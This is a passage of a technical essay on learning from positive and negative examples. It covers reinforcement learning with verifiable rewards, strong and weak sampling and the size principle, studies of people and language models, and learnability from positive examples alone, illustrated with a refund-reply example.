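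The bit count is also accurate only if the verdicts are correct, and errors matter most when one kind of verdict is rare. If 1% of attempts are correct and a checker misjudges 5% of attempts, only 16% of the attempts it passes are actually correct, so the most informative verdicts are also the least reliable. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower after training with incorrect reference answers than after training with clean ones. Training with random reference answers left its accuracy 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model.

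### Problems the model has not yet solved

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, came closer to testing the pass rate itself. They used the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model and MATH problems, again with eight attempts at each problem. In each run, they updated the model only on problems with a given number of successes, either zero, one, four or eight.

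Training only on problems with no successes raised Pass@256 above the untrained model's level on two difficult tests, while training on problems with more successes tended to lower Pass@256. If a problem's pass rate is 5%, each failure carries only 0.07 bits, so the bit count does not easily explain why training on many such failures helped the model solve more problems.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to how Pass@256 is calculated. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further training on that problem can't improve the score. That training can still make the model produce its most common solutions even more often and make other problems harder to solve. In ordinary training, problems solved in seven or eight of eight attempts grew from 16% to 64% of the total. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through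 the data, average Pass@1 on the two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while Pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

On this account, rewards for correct answers damage diversity mainly when they continue for too long on problems the model can already solve. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is consistent with this. Its method averages the updates from successful attempts only, dividing their total by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts, so raising a problem's pass rate by one point counts a hundred times as much when the pass rate is 1% as when it is nearly 100%. The paper reports up to a twentyfold gain over GRPO in how efficiently the model uses repeated attempts. In practice, the method also subtracts the average update over all attempts to reduce noise, which amounts to penalising failures.

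Some failures on unsolved problems are more useful than others. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) compared a model's failures on problems it was about to solve with its failures on problems it kept getting wrong. In the first group, the model tended to be more uncertain near the beginning of its answers. A penalty at that point can shift the model toward other approaches, because it still gives them a reasonable probability. According to the paper, when the model is confident throughout a wrong answer, a penalty mostly reinforces dead ends.

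### Other starting models

Penalties alone have worked less well on other models. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards only, penalties only and both together on three models.

| Starting model | Rewards only | Penalties only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Improved, but less than with both | Improved, but less than with both |
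| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fell, then recovered by guessing answers without reasoning | No steady progress, with garbled text |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Got worse | Got worse |

One would expect the garbled text if penalties keep moving probability away from likely tokens without any reward to guide where it goes. Zhu and colleagues saw a milder version in their own work, where performance declined after hundreds of steps of penalties alone. Adding small rewards prevented the decline.

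A rule based only on the pass rate has trouble explaining the third model. That model had already learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, and it scored much higher than the other two after training on both kinds of verdict. If it also started with the highest pass rate, its failures should have been especially informative, but training on penalties alone made it worse. Tang and colleagues varied the balance between rewards and penalties for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and got the best results when rewards had half the weight of penalties.

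A weak starting model may also reach right answers by bad reasoning. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that training only on whether the final answer is right can then settle on the bad reasoning. In the paper's example, training succeeds if the starting model picks the correct intermediate task often enough. Otherwise, other tasks lead to right answers by luck often enough that the model learns to pick them instead. Showing such a model the correct steps would help it more than marking another final answer right or wrong.

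### An experiment that could settle it

None of these experiments varies the pass rate and the type of verdict separately. When Chen and colleagues trained on problems with no successes, every verdict was negative, and when they trained on problems with eight successes, every verdict was positive. Their results could therefore reflect problem difficulty, the type of verdict, or both.

A better test would first sort problems by pass rate, measured on a separate set of attempts. Within each group, one copy of the model would learn only from successes and another only from failures, with equal numbers of verdicts and updates of equal total size. A third copy would learn from the same number of supplied solutions, including some to problems the model never solves. The researchers would repeat this with weak and strong starting models, run each condition several times, and measure Pass@1 and Pass@256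 on new problems of similar difficulty.

If a model learns more from more surprising results, successes should teach it more than failures when its pass rate is below 50%, and less when the rate is above 50%. If failures teach more even on the hardest problems, the model's existing knowledge of the alternatives would matter more than how surprising each result is.

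## How the examples were chosen

A learner can draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on how someone chose them. Suppose the kettle shop's manager pulls ten acceptable replies at random from the clerk's outbox, and all ten offer a refund or a replacement. If the shop often accepted refusals, the manager would probably have pulled at least one, so the system has some reason to think refusals are unacceptable. If the manager had looked only for replies that offer a refund or a replacement, the same ten replies would give the system no such reason.

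### Strong and weak sampling

Strong sampling means drawing examples at random from inside the concept. Weak sampling means drawing cases without regard to the concept and then labeling each one.

*Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) illustrates the difference with a scientist who wants to know which animals have a certain property. There are twenty kinds of animal, five of them mammals, and the scientist's two hypotheses are that all twenty kinds have the property and that only the mammals do. Under weak sampling, the scientist picks an animal at random from all twenty, gets a lion, and finds that it has the property. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the result favours neither. Under strong sampling, someone has put every animal with the property in a room, and the scientist sees one at random, again a lion. The chance of seeing the lion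 is one in five if only mammals are in the room and one in twenty if all the animals are, so the lion favours the mammal hypothesis by 4 to 1.

If a hypothesis covers s cases and each is equally likely to be drawn, the probability of drawing any particular case is 1/s. The probability of drawing a particular series of n examples is (1/s)ⁿ, or zero if the hypothesis excludes any of them. Smaller hypotheses that fit the examples therefore become more probable relative to larger ones with every draw. Psychologists call this the size principle.

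Suppose a hidden rule covers some of the numbers from 1 to 100, and four random draws from those numbers give 60, 80, 10 and 30.

| Rule | Numbers covered | Chance of these four draws | How many times less likely than under "multiples of ten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiples of ten | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Multiples of five | 20 | 1 in 160,000 | 16 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 625 |
| Any number | 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

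Under strong sampling, the four examples favour "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by 625 to 1. Under weak sampling they favour neither, because all four numbers satisfy both rules.

The learner multiplies these odds by its initial ones. If it initially thought "even numbers" ten times as likely as "multiples of ten", it would now favour "multiples of ten" by 62.5 to 1. The initial odds also have to keep the learner from memorising its examples, because the size principle favours a rule that accepts only the four numbers 10, 30, 60 and 80 over "multiples of ten" by 39 to 1.

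### Gaps as unstated negative evidence

The factor of 625 comes from the numbers that did not appear. If the rule were "even numbers", about four draws in five would give an even number that isn't a multiple of ten, such as 42 or 68. The chance of avoiding all such numbers in four draws is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. Each new multiple of ten is therefore evidence that 42 doesn't fit the rule, even though nobody has labelled it unacceptable.

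An explicit negative works faster than positives when a wrong rule would have included it. If the rule is "multiples of ten", being told that 42 does not fit eliminates "even numbers". A learner that tests random numbers from 1 to 100 would find an even number that does not fit after two and a half tests on average. If it saw only the positives from those tests, they would be random draws from the multiples of ten, so it could still learn from the absence of other even numbers. But only one test in ten would produce a positive, so it would take about 40 tests to get four positives, which would favour "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by 625 to 1.

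Random negatives also favour some hypotheses over others, but in the opposite direction from positives. *How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) shows that a negative drawn at random from outside the concept favours the largest hypothesis that excludes it. The number 7 is one of 50 numbers outside "even numbers" and one of 90 outside "multiples of ten", so it favours "even numbers" by 1.8 to 1. A random positive such as 60 favours "multiples of ten" by 5 to 1. If the numbers ran to 1,000 instead of 100 but the two rules still covered 50 and 10 of them, the positive would still favour "multiples of ten" by 5 to 1, but the negative would favour "even numbers" by only 1.04 to 1. For sparse concepts, positives therefore also shift belief more between rules that the examples don't contradict.

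### When someone selected the examples for another reason

Real demonstrations are seldom a random sample of everything a teacher would accept. Developers may use the ones that are easiest to collect, hire one group of people to write them, or have a reviewer remove some. A type of output may then be missing because it is forbidden or rare, or because of how the developers built the collection.

Suppose the kettle system is choosing between a narrow rule, which requires every reply to offer a refund or a replacement, and a broad rule, which also allows refusals. Under the broad rule, 40% of the clerk's acceptable replies would be refusals. The chance of seeing no refusals in ten random replies would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so ten replies without a refusal favour the narrow rule by about 165 to 1.

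Now suppose the manager collected only replies for which the customer thanked the clerk, because the shop had already saved those in a folder. Half of the customers who get a refund or a replacement thank the clerk, but only 2% of those who are refused do. Refusals would then make up only 2.6% of the folder even if they were acceptable, so ten replies with no refusals would favour the narrow rule by only 1.3 to 1. The manager would need about 194 such replies from the folder to get as much evidence as from ten random ones.

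| How the manager obtained the ten replies | Expected share of refusals if the shop accepts them | Odds in favour of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| At random, when refusals are common | 40% | 165 to 1 |
| At random, when refusals are rare | 5% | 1.7 to 1 |
| From the folder of thank-yous | 2.6% | 1.3 to 1 |
| After a reviewer removed every refusal to save space | 0% | 1 to 1 |

In the last case, even a million replies would provide no evidence about refusals. If the reviewer had removed refusals because the shop forbids them, their absence would settle whether the system should write them. The system can't tell from the emails alone which happened.

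Relying on one group of writers causes a different problem, because their examples are not independent. Navarro, Dry and Lee, in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, imagine someone learning how strong beer is from two glasses of Victoria Bitter at 4.6% alcohol, a Tooheys New at 4.6% and a Coopers Pale Ale at 4.5%. Four random draws would be good evidence that all beer is between 4% and 5%, but two of these are the same beer and all are Australian, so the drinker shouldn't be too surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%. If ten replies from one clerk carry only as much information as two independent ones, the odds of 165 to 1 in the refusal example fall to 2.8 to 1.

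Navarro and colleagues suggest that a cautious learner could treat each example as a strong sample with probability θ and a weak one otherwise. When a hypothesis covers s of N possible cases, each example that fits it then has likelihood

(1 − θ)/N + θ/s.

With θ = 1, the four examples still favor "multiples of ten" over "even numbers" by 625 to 1. The odds fall to 181 to 1 with θ = 0.5 and to 9 to 1 with θ = 0.1. A learner can therefore learn something from which cases are missing even if it seriously doubts the independence of its examples, as long as it doesn't suspect that a filter removed one type of case entirely.

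### What adults and infants infer

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum tested the size principle on eight people. They saw random examples of a hidden number rule and estimated the probability that other numbers would fit it. After seeing only the number 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the other powers of two and rejected nearly everything else, although "even numbers" fits the examples just as well. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers nearby, and their ratings fell below 50% two or three numbers beyond the examples.

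A model that used the size principle and averaged over all remaining rules explained 91% of the variation in the ratings. Without the size principle, it explained 74%, because it did not become stricter as examples accumulated. A third version kept the principle but always used the smallest rule that fit the examples, and explained only 47%.

A larger collection of answers to the same kind of puzzle gives the size principle less support. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, measured how far several models' predictions diverged from people's answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The full model scored 0.36 with standard settings and 0.30 after tuning, while a version without the size principle scored 0.33. A model's fit also can't show whether people would answer differently if they knew the examples had been chosen another way.

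*Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) varied how the examples were chosen. Babies, who averaged 15 months old, watched an experimenter take blue balls from a box of blue and yellow ones and squeeze each ball to make it squeak. The experimenter then handed each baby a yellow ball, which didn't squeak, and recorded whether the baby squeezed it.

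| Balls in the box | What the baby saw | Babies who squeezed the yellow ball |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blue, 4 yellow | Experimenter takes out three blue balls | 80% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter takes out three blue balls | 33%, and 38% in a repeat |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter takes out two blue balls | 47% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Experimenter takes out one blue ball | 82% |
| 4 blue, 12 yellow | Three blue balls fall out when the experimenter shakes the box | 76% |

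Someone picking at random from the mostly yellow box would get three blue balls only once in 140 tries, so the experimenter was probably picking them on purpose, perhaps because only the blue ones squeaked. Most babies didn't expect the yellow ball to squeak. When the same three blue balls fell out by chance, most babies squeezed the yellow one. The amount of squeaking they had seen doesn't alone explain the difference, because 82% also squeezed the yellow ball after the experimenter had squeezed a single blue one six times. Each group had only about 15 to 17 babies, but the differences are large.

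Adults have been less consistent. Fernbach gave 41 Brown University students pairs of arguments about whether raccoons share a property with other animals. One argument might cite only lions, and the other lions, tigers and house cats. Under strong sampling, the three cats should suggest that only cats have the property, which would make the longer argument weaker.

Some students read that the researcher had opened a book at random pages in a section listing animals with the property, which is strong sampling. They preferred the longer argument 43% of the time and the shorter one 30% of the time, so even they more often treated extra examples as extra support. The sampling story still made a clear difference, because students who read that the researcher had chosen animals and then checked each one preferred the longer argument 73% of the time. Students who were told nothing about the sampling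 preferred it 66% of the time, so strong sampling does not seem to have been their default assumption.

People also respond to filters like the one in the thank-you folder. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) showed students twenty small birds from an island, all with "plaxium blood". Some students were told that the researchers had only had time to sample small birds. Others were told that the researchers had sampled only animals that tested positive for plaxium, so any other kind of animal with plaxium could have turned up. In four experiments, the second group was less willing to believe that other animals had plaxium. As the paper's model predicted, the difference shrank when students also saw five animals without plaxium, because these gave the first group information that the second could already infer from the absence of other animals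 in the sample.

These studies are good evidence that people can take sampling into account, but weaker evidence that they do so in the proportions the size principle requires. Navarro and colleagues reached a similar view when they estimated θ for individual participants. Most participants behaved as if they assumed a mixture of strong and weak sampling, and the mixture varied widely from person to person.

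### Examples from a helpful teacher

A good teacher doesn't draw examples at random, even from inside the concept. *Showing versus Doing* compares two sets of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. A random process that can repeat numbers is equally likely to produce either set, but a beginner who sees the first will probably conclude that the rule is "the number 2". A helpful teacher would choose the second, because it does more to distinguish the right rule from the alternatives. In the standard model, a teacher who wants to convey hypothesis h chooses example d with probability

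P_teacher(d | h) = P_learner(h | d)^α / Σ P_learner(h | d′)^α

where the sum runs over all the examples d′ that the teacher could give. P_learner(h | d) is how strongly the learner would believe h after seeing d. When α is 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as α grows the teacher more reliably chooses the most helpful example.

A learner who knows this can also draw conclusions from the examples the teacher passed over. In a case from Voorspoels and colleagues, a learner is told that Mozart's music produces alpha waves in the brain and the sound of a waterfall doesn't, and wants to know whether all music produces them or only classical music. Suppose the teacher could have used either the waterfall or the rock band Metallica as the second example.

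| How the speaker chose the second example | Chance of mentioning the waterfall if only classical music works | Chance if all music works | Odds in favour of all music |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the two sounds | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 to 1 |
| At random from those that don't work | 1/2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| To help the learner, with α = 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 to 1 |
| To help the learner, with α = 3 | 1/9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |

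If only classical music worked, a helpful speaker would probably have given Metallica as the negative example, to rule out "all music". The speaker chose the waterfall instead, which suggests that Metallica works too. A negative example can therefore make a learner accept more cases.

Voorspoels and colleagues found this effect in people. Students who knew only about Mozart, or about a similar single example from another subject, gave an average chance of 35% that the property extended to a less similar case, such as the band Nirvana. Adding a distant negative, such as the sound of a falling rock, raised the average to 54%. In a later experiment with 200 Americans, some learned that earlier participants had picked the negative because it was helpful, while others drew it from a set of face-down cards. The negative led the first group to generalize more widely but had no detectable effect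 on the second. The two groups also saw different practice and filler questions, designed to make each explanation of the negative's origin believable, so the explanations may not account for all of the difference.

Diverse positive examples work in a similar way. People are more willing to extend a property to all mammals after learning that dogs and whales share it than after learning that dogs and cats do. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* attributes this difference to people's beliefs about how the examples were chosen. The kettle system would therefore learn even more from one good refusal among the clerk's ten replies if it could take into account that the clerk had picked the set to show the full range.

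In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) studied which examples people choose when they can use both positive and negative ones. They asked 40 online workers to teach a friend four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" and "begins and ends with square brackets", and used the results from 39 of them. The teachers could give as many examples as they liked, in any mixture.

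The teachers gave between one and thirteen examples, with roughly equal numbers of positives and negatives overall. They used slightly more negatives for the five-digit rule and slightly more positives for "ends in s". The negatives tended to be near misses, and many were small edits of a positive. One teacher gave "[dog]" as a positive and "dog" as a negative, then did the same with "cat" and "123". When teachers gave a group of similar strings, they started with a positive 102 times and a negative 28 times.

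The teachers' mixture of positive and negative examples is close to the way Winston taught his program about arches, and it counts against treating the two kinds as competing alternatives. Other people often worked out the rules from these examples, but the teachers' preference doesn't prove that the mixture is best.

Ouyang and Frank also built two simple learners. One assumed that the strings had been chosen at random, and the other assumed that a helpful teacher had chosen them. The second generally did better, in one case giving the correct rule a probability of 80% when the first gave it 25%. However, each learner had to choose among only three candidate rules, and the second relied on a collection of examples that people had used to teach those rules. A learner that wrongly assumes a helpful teacher could be badly misled, since it might take the missing refusals in the thank-you folder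 as a deliberate hint.

### Whether language models take sampling into account

Supervised fine-tuning has a version of the size principle built in, because it maximises the summed log probability of the demonstrations. If a model could only spread its probability evenly over s possible replies to each prompt, the sum for n demonstrations would be −n log s, which is highest for the smallest set that contains them all. The sum doesn't depend on why a reply is missing from the demonstrations, so its absence has the same effect whether a reviewer filtered it out or it was banned. Real models don't spread probability evenly, though, and training on one output can also make similar unseen outputs more likely.

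Research on grammar suggests that this second effect can be strong. English speakers say that a magician "made the rabbit disappear" but rarely that the magician "disappeared the rabbit". One theory is that children learn to avoid the odd form because they keep hearing the usual one where the odd one could have appeared. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models generalise well from patterns they have seen but do not use the absence of a form as people do. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) removed the usual forms from the training text. If models learned from hearing the usual form in place of the odd one, this should have made the odd forms more likely, but it made them less likely. The usual form seems to have served as indirect positive evidence for the odd one.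 The question remains open, since *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) presents causal evidence that models do learn from such absences.

Other researchers have put examples in a model's prompt instead of its training data. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) found in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* that GPT-4 mostly matched people when judging how far a property extends. The notable exception was when additional similar examples should narrow the conclusion, as with Fernbach's three cats.

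*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on Tenenbaum's number puzzle and a version with cities. In the cities version, Austin, Dallas and Houston suggest "cities in Texas" more strongly than "cities in the United States". With a plain prompt, the models showed little preference for the smallest rule. On the number puzzle, Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of questions, while people did so for 24%. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o's preference for the smallest rule grew with the number of examples, much as people's did.

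A model's match with the smallest rule could improve as examples accumulate, even if the model ignored how they were chosen. It could accept only numbers that have every property the examples share. After the single example 64, numbers would need every property of 64, which would exclude nearly everything. After 2, 16 and 4, the shared properties would be "even" and "power of two", which gives almost exactly the smallest rule.

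Bazigaran and Sohn found a different pattern in OpenAI's o1-mini. After one example, it usually accepted only that number. The researchers' model matched o1-mini's answers worst without the size principle, and best when it chose the smallest rule that fitted the examples. So o1-mini favoured narrow rules, but it may have done so whatever the source of the examples. The AI models in both studies are also well behind current ones.

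Neural networks can learn this behaviour through training. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a network that learned from 100,000 artificial puzzles based on Tenenbaum's model and then made predictions very similar to that model's. Current models also seem to understand the teacher's side. In *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026), most of the models chose what to show a learner much as an ideal teacher would. But a model that chooses helpful examples may not notice when someone else has chosen examples for another purpose.

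To test whether a model considers how its examples were chosen, researchers would have to keep the examples the same and change only the account of where they came from. They could show a model 60, 80, 10 and 30 and ask how likely 42 is to fit the rule. In one prompt, they would tell the model that a program had drawn the four at random from all the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit. In another, they would say that someone had tested only multiples of ten. A learner that considered only the rules "multiples of ten" and "even numbers", and started with them equally likely, should give 42 a probability of about 0.2% in the first case and 50% in the second. Telling the model that someone had tested random numbers from 1 to 100 wouldn't work, because drawing four multiples of ten in a row would be a one-in-10,000 coincidence under either rule, and the model might reasonably doubt the story.

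The test should vary the number of examples and use invented categories as well as numbers, since the number puzzle may be in the models' training data. Under random sampling, more examples should steadily lower the model's confidence in 42, while under the filter they should make no difference. Another prompt could present the examples as a helpful teacher's choices and add a distant negative, as in the alpha-wave experiment.

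Fine-tuning needs a separate test, because a model that reasons well about a filter described in its prompt might still learn the bias that the same filter creates in its training data. Two copies of a model could train on the same refund emails, one with a note saying they were a random sample of approved replies and the other with a note saying a reviewer had removed all the refusals. Both copies would then answer customers whose claims the shop should refuse. If they offered refunds equally often, the notes would have made no difference to what they learned.

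## Whether positive examples alone can fix the boundary

Even a random sample of good replies contains nothing from outside the acceptable region. Learning theorists have shown that whether a learner can still find the region's boundary depends on which rules it considers possible, and on whether it has to find the boundary exactly or only classify most new cases correctly.

### A rectangle around the good examples

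Suppose the kettle shop accepts a reply if its length is between two limits and the refund it offers is between two others. On a chart with length along one axis and refund along the other, the acceptable replies fill a rectangle. The system is given the form of this rule but not the four limits, so it draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains every good reply it has seen. The lecture notes for *CS 395T Computational Learning Theory* (2005) point out that this rectangle always lies inside the true one. The system therefore never accepts a bad reply, and its only mistakes are to reject good replies that fall outside its own rectangle.

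The class notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) show that the error rate is at most ε, except with probability δ, if the number of random examples m satisfies

m ≥ (4/ε) ln(4/δ).

The proof, which also appears in *Bounding the Fat Shattering Dimension of a Composition Function Class* (2011), uses four strips along the inside edges of the true rectangle. Each strip is wide enough to contain a share ε/4 of the examples. If at least one of the m training examples lands in every strip, the system's rectangle reaches into all four, so the part of the true rectangle it misses lies within the strips and contains at most a share ε of the examples. The chance that all m examples miss a particular strip is (1 − ε/4)ᵐ, so the chance that any strip stays empty is at most 4(1 − ε/4)ᵐ. The formula gives the number of examples that reduces this bound to δ.

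For an error rate of 5% and a 5% chance of failure, the system needs 80 × ln 80, or 351 good replies. This is enough however the good replies are spread over the rectangle, and the error is often below 5%. If they are spread evenly, the smallest rectangle around 351 of them leaves out 1.1% of good replies on average.

The same reasoning applies to the four features that the shop might require, such as an order number. The system can treat every feature shared by all the examples as required. If it is wrong about order numbers, it will reject good replies that lack one, but a large random sample without any such replies suggests that they are rare. With four features that might be optional, the bound is again 351 examples. The clerk's ten replies are far too few, because if 5% of good replies had no order number, there would still be a 60% chance that all ten had one.

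### What the examples force the learner to accept

The smallest rectangle is an example of a closure. The closure of a set of positive examples is the set of cases that every hypothesis consistent with the examples accepts. Because the true rule is one of those hypotheses, a learner that accepts only cases in the closure never accepts one that the true rule rejects. If it accepts a case outside the closure, it risks an error, because at least one of those hypotheses rejects that case.

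A closure can also be too small to be useful, as in Yudkowsky's number puzzle, where the memorised list excluded every new number. The closure of a few points under the rectangle rule is much larger because the class contains no memorised lists. A learner given two good replies at opposite corners of a rectangle must accept everything inside it.

The number of examples a learner needs also depends on how flexible its class of hypotheses is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if it contains a hypothesis for every way of dividing them into accepted and rejected, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Ranges on a number line have a VC dimension of 2, because no range can accept the outer two of three points and reject the middle one. Upright rectangles have a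 VC dimension of 4. A learner given random positive and negative examples can learn a class to any desired accuracy, with a number of examples fixed in advance, if and only if the class's VC dimension is finite.

Some classes need no negatives at all. A class is intersection-closed if the overlap of any two of its hypotheses is also in the class. Two overlapping rectangles, for example, share a smaller rectangle. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) describes the standard method for these classes, which outputs the closure of the positives and ignores the negatives. If the VC dimension is d, it needs on the order of

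(1/ε)(d + ln(1/δ))

examples. This is optimal, so a learner that also used the negatives could improve on it by at most a constant factor.

"And" concepts are intersection-closed, since requiring both "black and square" and "square and large" gives another "and" concept. "Or" concepts are union-closed, since accepting whatever fits either of two "or" concepts gives another "or" concept. A learner can therefore find an "or" concept from negatives alone, by rejecting only the cases that every remaining hypothesis rejects. This agrees with Hovland's counts for the sixteen cards, in which positives were more efficient for "and" and negatives for "or".

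### Cutting off one point on a circle

Now suppose the shop scores replies on two qualities and accepts a reply if a weighted total is high enough. On a chart of the two scores, the acceptable region is a half-plane, the area on one side of a straight line. The system doesn't know the weights or even their signs. Half-planes have a VC dimension of 3 and are less flexible than rectangles, but no learner can reliably learn them from positive examples alone.

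If 1,000 points lie around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. A system that receives 100 of these points as random positive examples has to decide which of the remaining 900 or so to accept.

- All 1,000 points are acceptable, and new cases are equally likely to land on any of them.
- A line cuts off one unknown point, which is unacceptable. Half of all new cases land on that point, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 999.

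The 100 positives look practically the same in both situations. To keep its error rate below 5% in the first, the system can reject no more than 50 points, so it must accept at least 850 of the points it hasn't seen. But the unacceptable point in the second situation could be any of the unseen ones, so the system will probably accept it and misclassify about half of new cases. If the system instead rejects every unseen point, it will misclassify about 90% of new cases in the first situation.

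More examples would help with these 1,000 points, but a circle can hold any number of points, so no sample size is large enough for every case. Upright rectangles avoid this problem because they can cut off single points only at the top, bottom, left and right of a set. The spheres that one-class detectors draw around good examples have the same problem as half-planes, because the edge of a very large sphere is almost flat.

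Random labelled cases would quickly show which situation holds. In the second, half of them would land on the unacceptable point and be labelled "no", so ten cases would include at least one of these with a probability of 99.9%. Acceptable cases are not rare in this example, since they make up at least half of the total. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) proves that, in general, if a class can't be learned from positive examples alone, requiring at least half of all cases to be positive does not make it learnable.

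### The condition on intersections

Half-planes are simple, but their intersections include convex polygons with any number of sides. Given any finite set of points on a circle, a polygon can contain any subset of them and exclude each of the others with one side. Intersections of half-planes therefore have infinite VC dimension. This matters because the closure of the examples is the intersection of all hypotheses that fit them.

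A learner can learn a class from positive examples alone if and only if the finite intersections of its hypotheses have finite VC dimension. The table applies this condition to four classes.

| Rules the learner considers | VC dimension | VC dimension of their intersections | Learnable from positives alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A maximum length, or no maximum | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Upright rectangles | 4 | 4 | Yes |
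| Half-planes | 3 | Infinite | No |
| Everything, or everything but one case (out of infinitely many) | 1 | Infinite | No |

The last row describes a block list with at most one entry. Hardly any class is easier to learn from random labelled cases, since a single negative identifies the forbidden case. From positives alone, a learner can never tell that a particular unseen case is the forbidden one. The roles reverse for "nothing but one case", where a single positive is enough.

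In Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, from which the modern theory of learning developed, the learner received random positive examples and could ask whether particular cases belonged to the concept. It was not allowed to accept anything outside the concept. Valiant defended the focus on positive examples by remarking that someone discussing the attributes of elephants may not want to discuss those of non-elephants. In 1987 Balas Natarajan removed the questions and characterised the classes that remained learnable when the learner also had to choose its answer from the class. Mihaly Gereb-Graus, Haim Shvaytser and Jyrki Kivinen then extended the analysis to learners that could output any rule, which led to the condition on intersections. Lee and colleagues call the outcome largely negative, because almost none of the classes that interest researchers meet that condition.

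### Letting the learner ask questions

Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, returned to the original model and found that half-planes are learnable if the learner can ask questions. Their method for two dimensions starts with the smallest convex polygon that contains the positive examples. At each corner, the learner extends the two sides that meet there and adds a third line beyond the other examples, forming a triangle around all the positives. It then asks whether the triangle's three corners are acceptable.

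If all three answers are yes, the whole triangle must be acceptable, because a straight line can't cut into a triangle without cutting off a corner. At least one suitable triangle always exists. If the true boundary line moved towards the polygon without turning, it would touch the polygon at some corner, and the triangle from that corner can fit on the acceptable side. The learner doesn't know which corner this is, so it tries them all, using at most three questions for each positive example. Its final answer is only a triangle, so it can't memorise a complicated polygon, and a moderate number of positives is enough for the triangle to cover nearly all the acceptable cases.

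The learner must be able to ask about any point, including ones that would never come up in practice. Suppose the shop describes each reply by twenty yes-or-no features and accepts it if a weighted total is high enough. There are about a million combinations, and for each one, some choice of weights rejects it and accepts all the others. A learner that can ask only about real combinations might therefore have to search nearly a million of them for one exception. Hanneke and colleagues prove that under this restriction, questions no longer make such rules learnable as the number of features grows. The geometric method would need to ask about a reply with half an order number, which the clerk couldn't judge.

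### Learning from good replies and unlabelled ones

A learner can often do without labelled negatives if it also has unlabelled examples of the cases it will face. In the circle example, about half of all unlabelled cases would land on the cut-off point, but none of the positives would. The system could then infer that this point is unacceptable. The gap in the positives is informative because the unlabelled cases show how often the point would otherwise have appeared. The size principle similarly depends on knowing which cases a wider rule would have produced.

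Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, analyse a simple strategy that other researchers proposed in 2002. Among the hypotheses that accept every positive example, the learner picks the one that accepts the fewest unlabelled cases. This works for every class with a finite VC dimension d, including half-planes, and it needs on the order of

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

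examples of each kind. The learner doesn't need to know what share of cases is acceptable. The result does assume that the positives are a random sample of the acceptable cases, that the unlabelled cases are a random sample of everything the learner will face, and that the class contains a perfect rule.

Extra positives can't always make up for missing unlabelled cases. Mansouri and Ben-David define the "claw number" of a class as the largest number h such that, in arbitrarily large sets of points, the hypotheses can cut off any h points and keep all the others. Half-planes have a claw number of 1. If h is at least 1, the learner needs on the order of (h + ln(1/δ))/ε unlabelled cases no matter how many positives it has. In the circle example, the cut-off point never appears among the positives, however many there are. If 5% of cases landed on that point, the learner would have to see about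 twenty unlabelled cases on average before it came up once. Unlabelled cases can't replace positives either, since the number of positives the learner needs grows in proportion to d/ε even with unlimited unlabelled data.

A biased collection of positives has to be larger than an unbiased one. If it contains some acceptable cases at only a fraction r of their natural rate, the bound on the number of positives needed grows in proportion to 1/r. In the folder of thank-you emails, refusals made up 2.6% of replies when they should have made up 40%, so r is 0.065 and the shop might need about fifteen times as many good replies. If the filter had removed every refusal, r would be zero and there would be no finite bound.

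The lack of a perfect rule causes more trouble. Without knowing the share α of cases that are acceptable, a learner can guarantee only that its error is at most about

max(α, 1 − α) / min(α, 1 − α)

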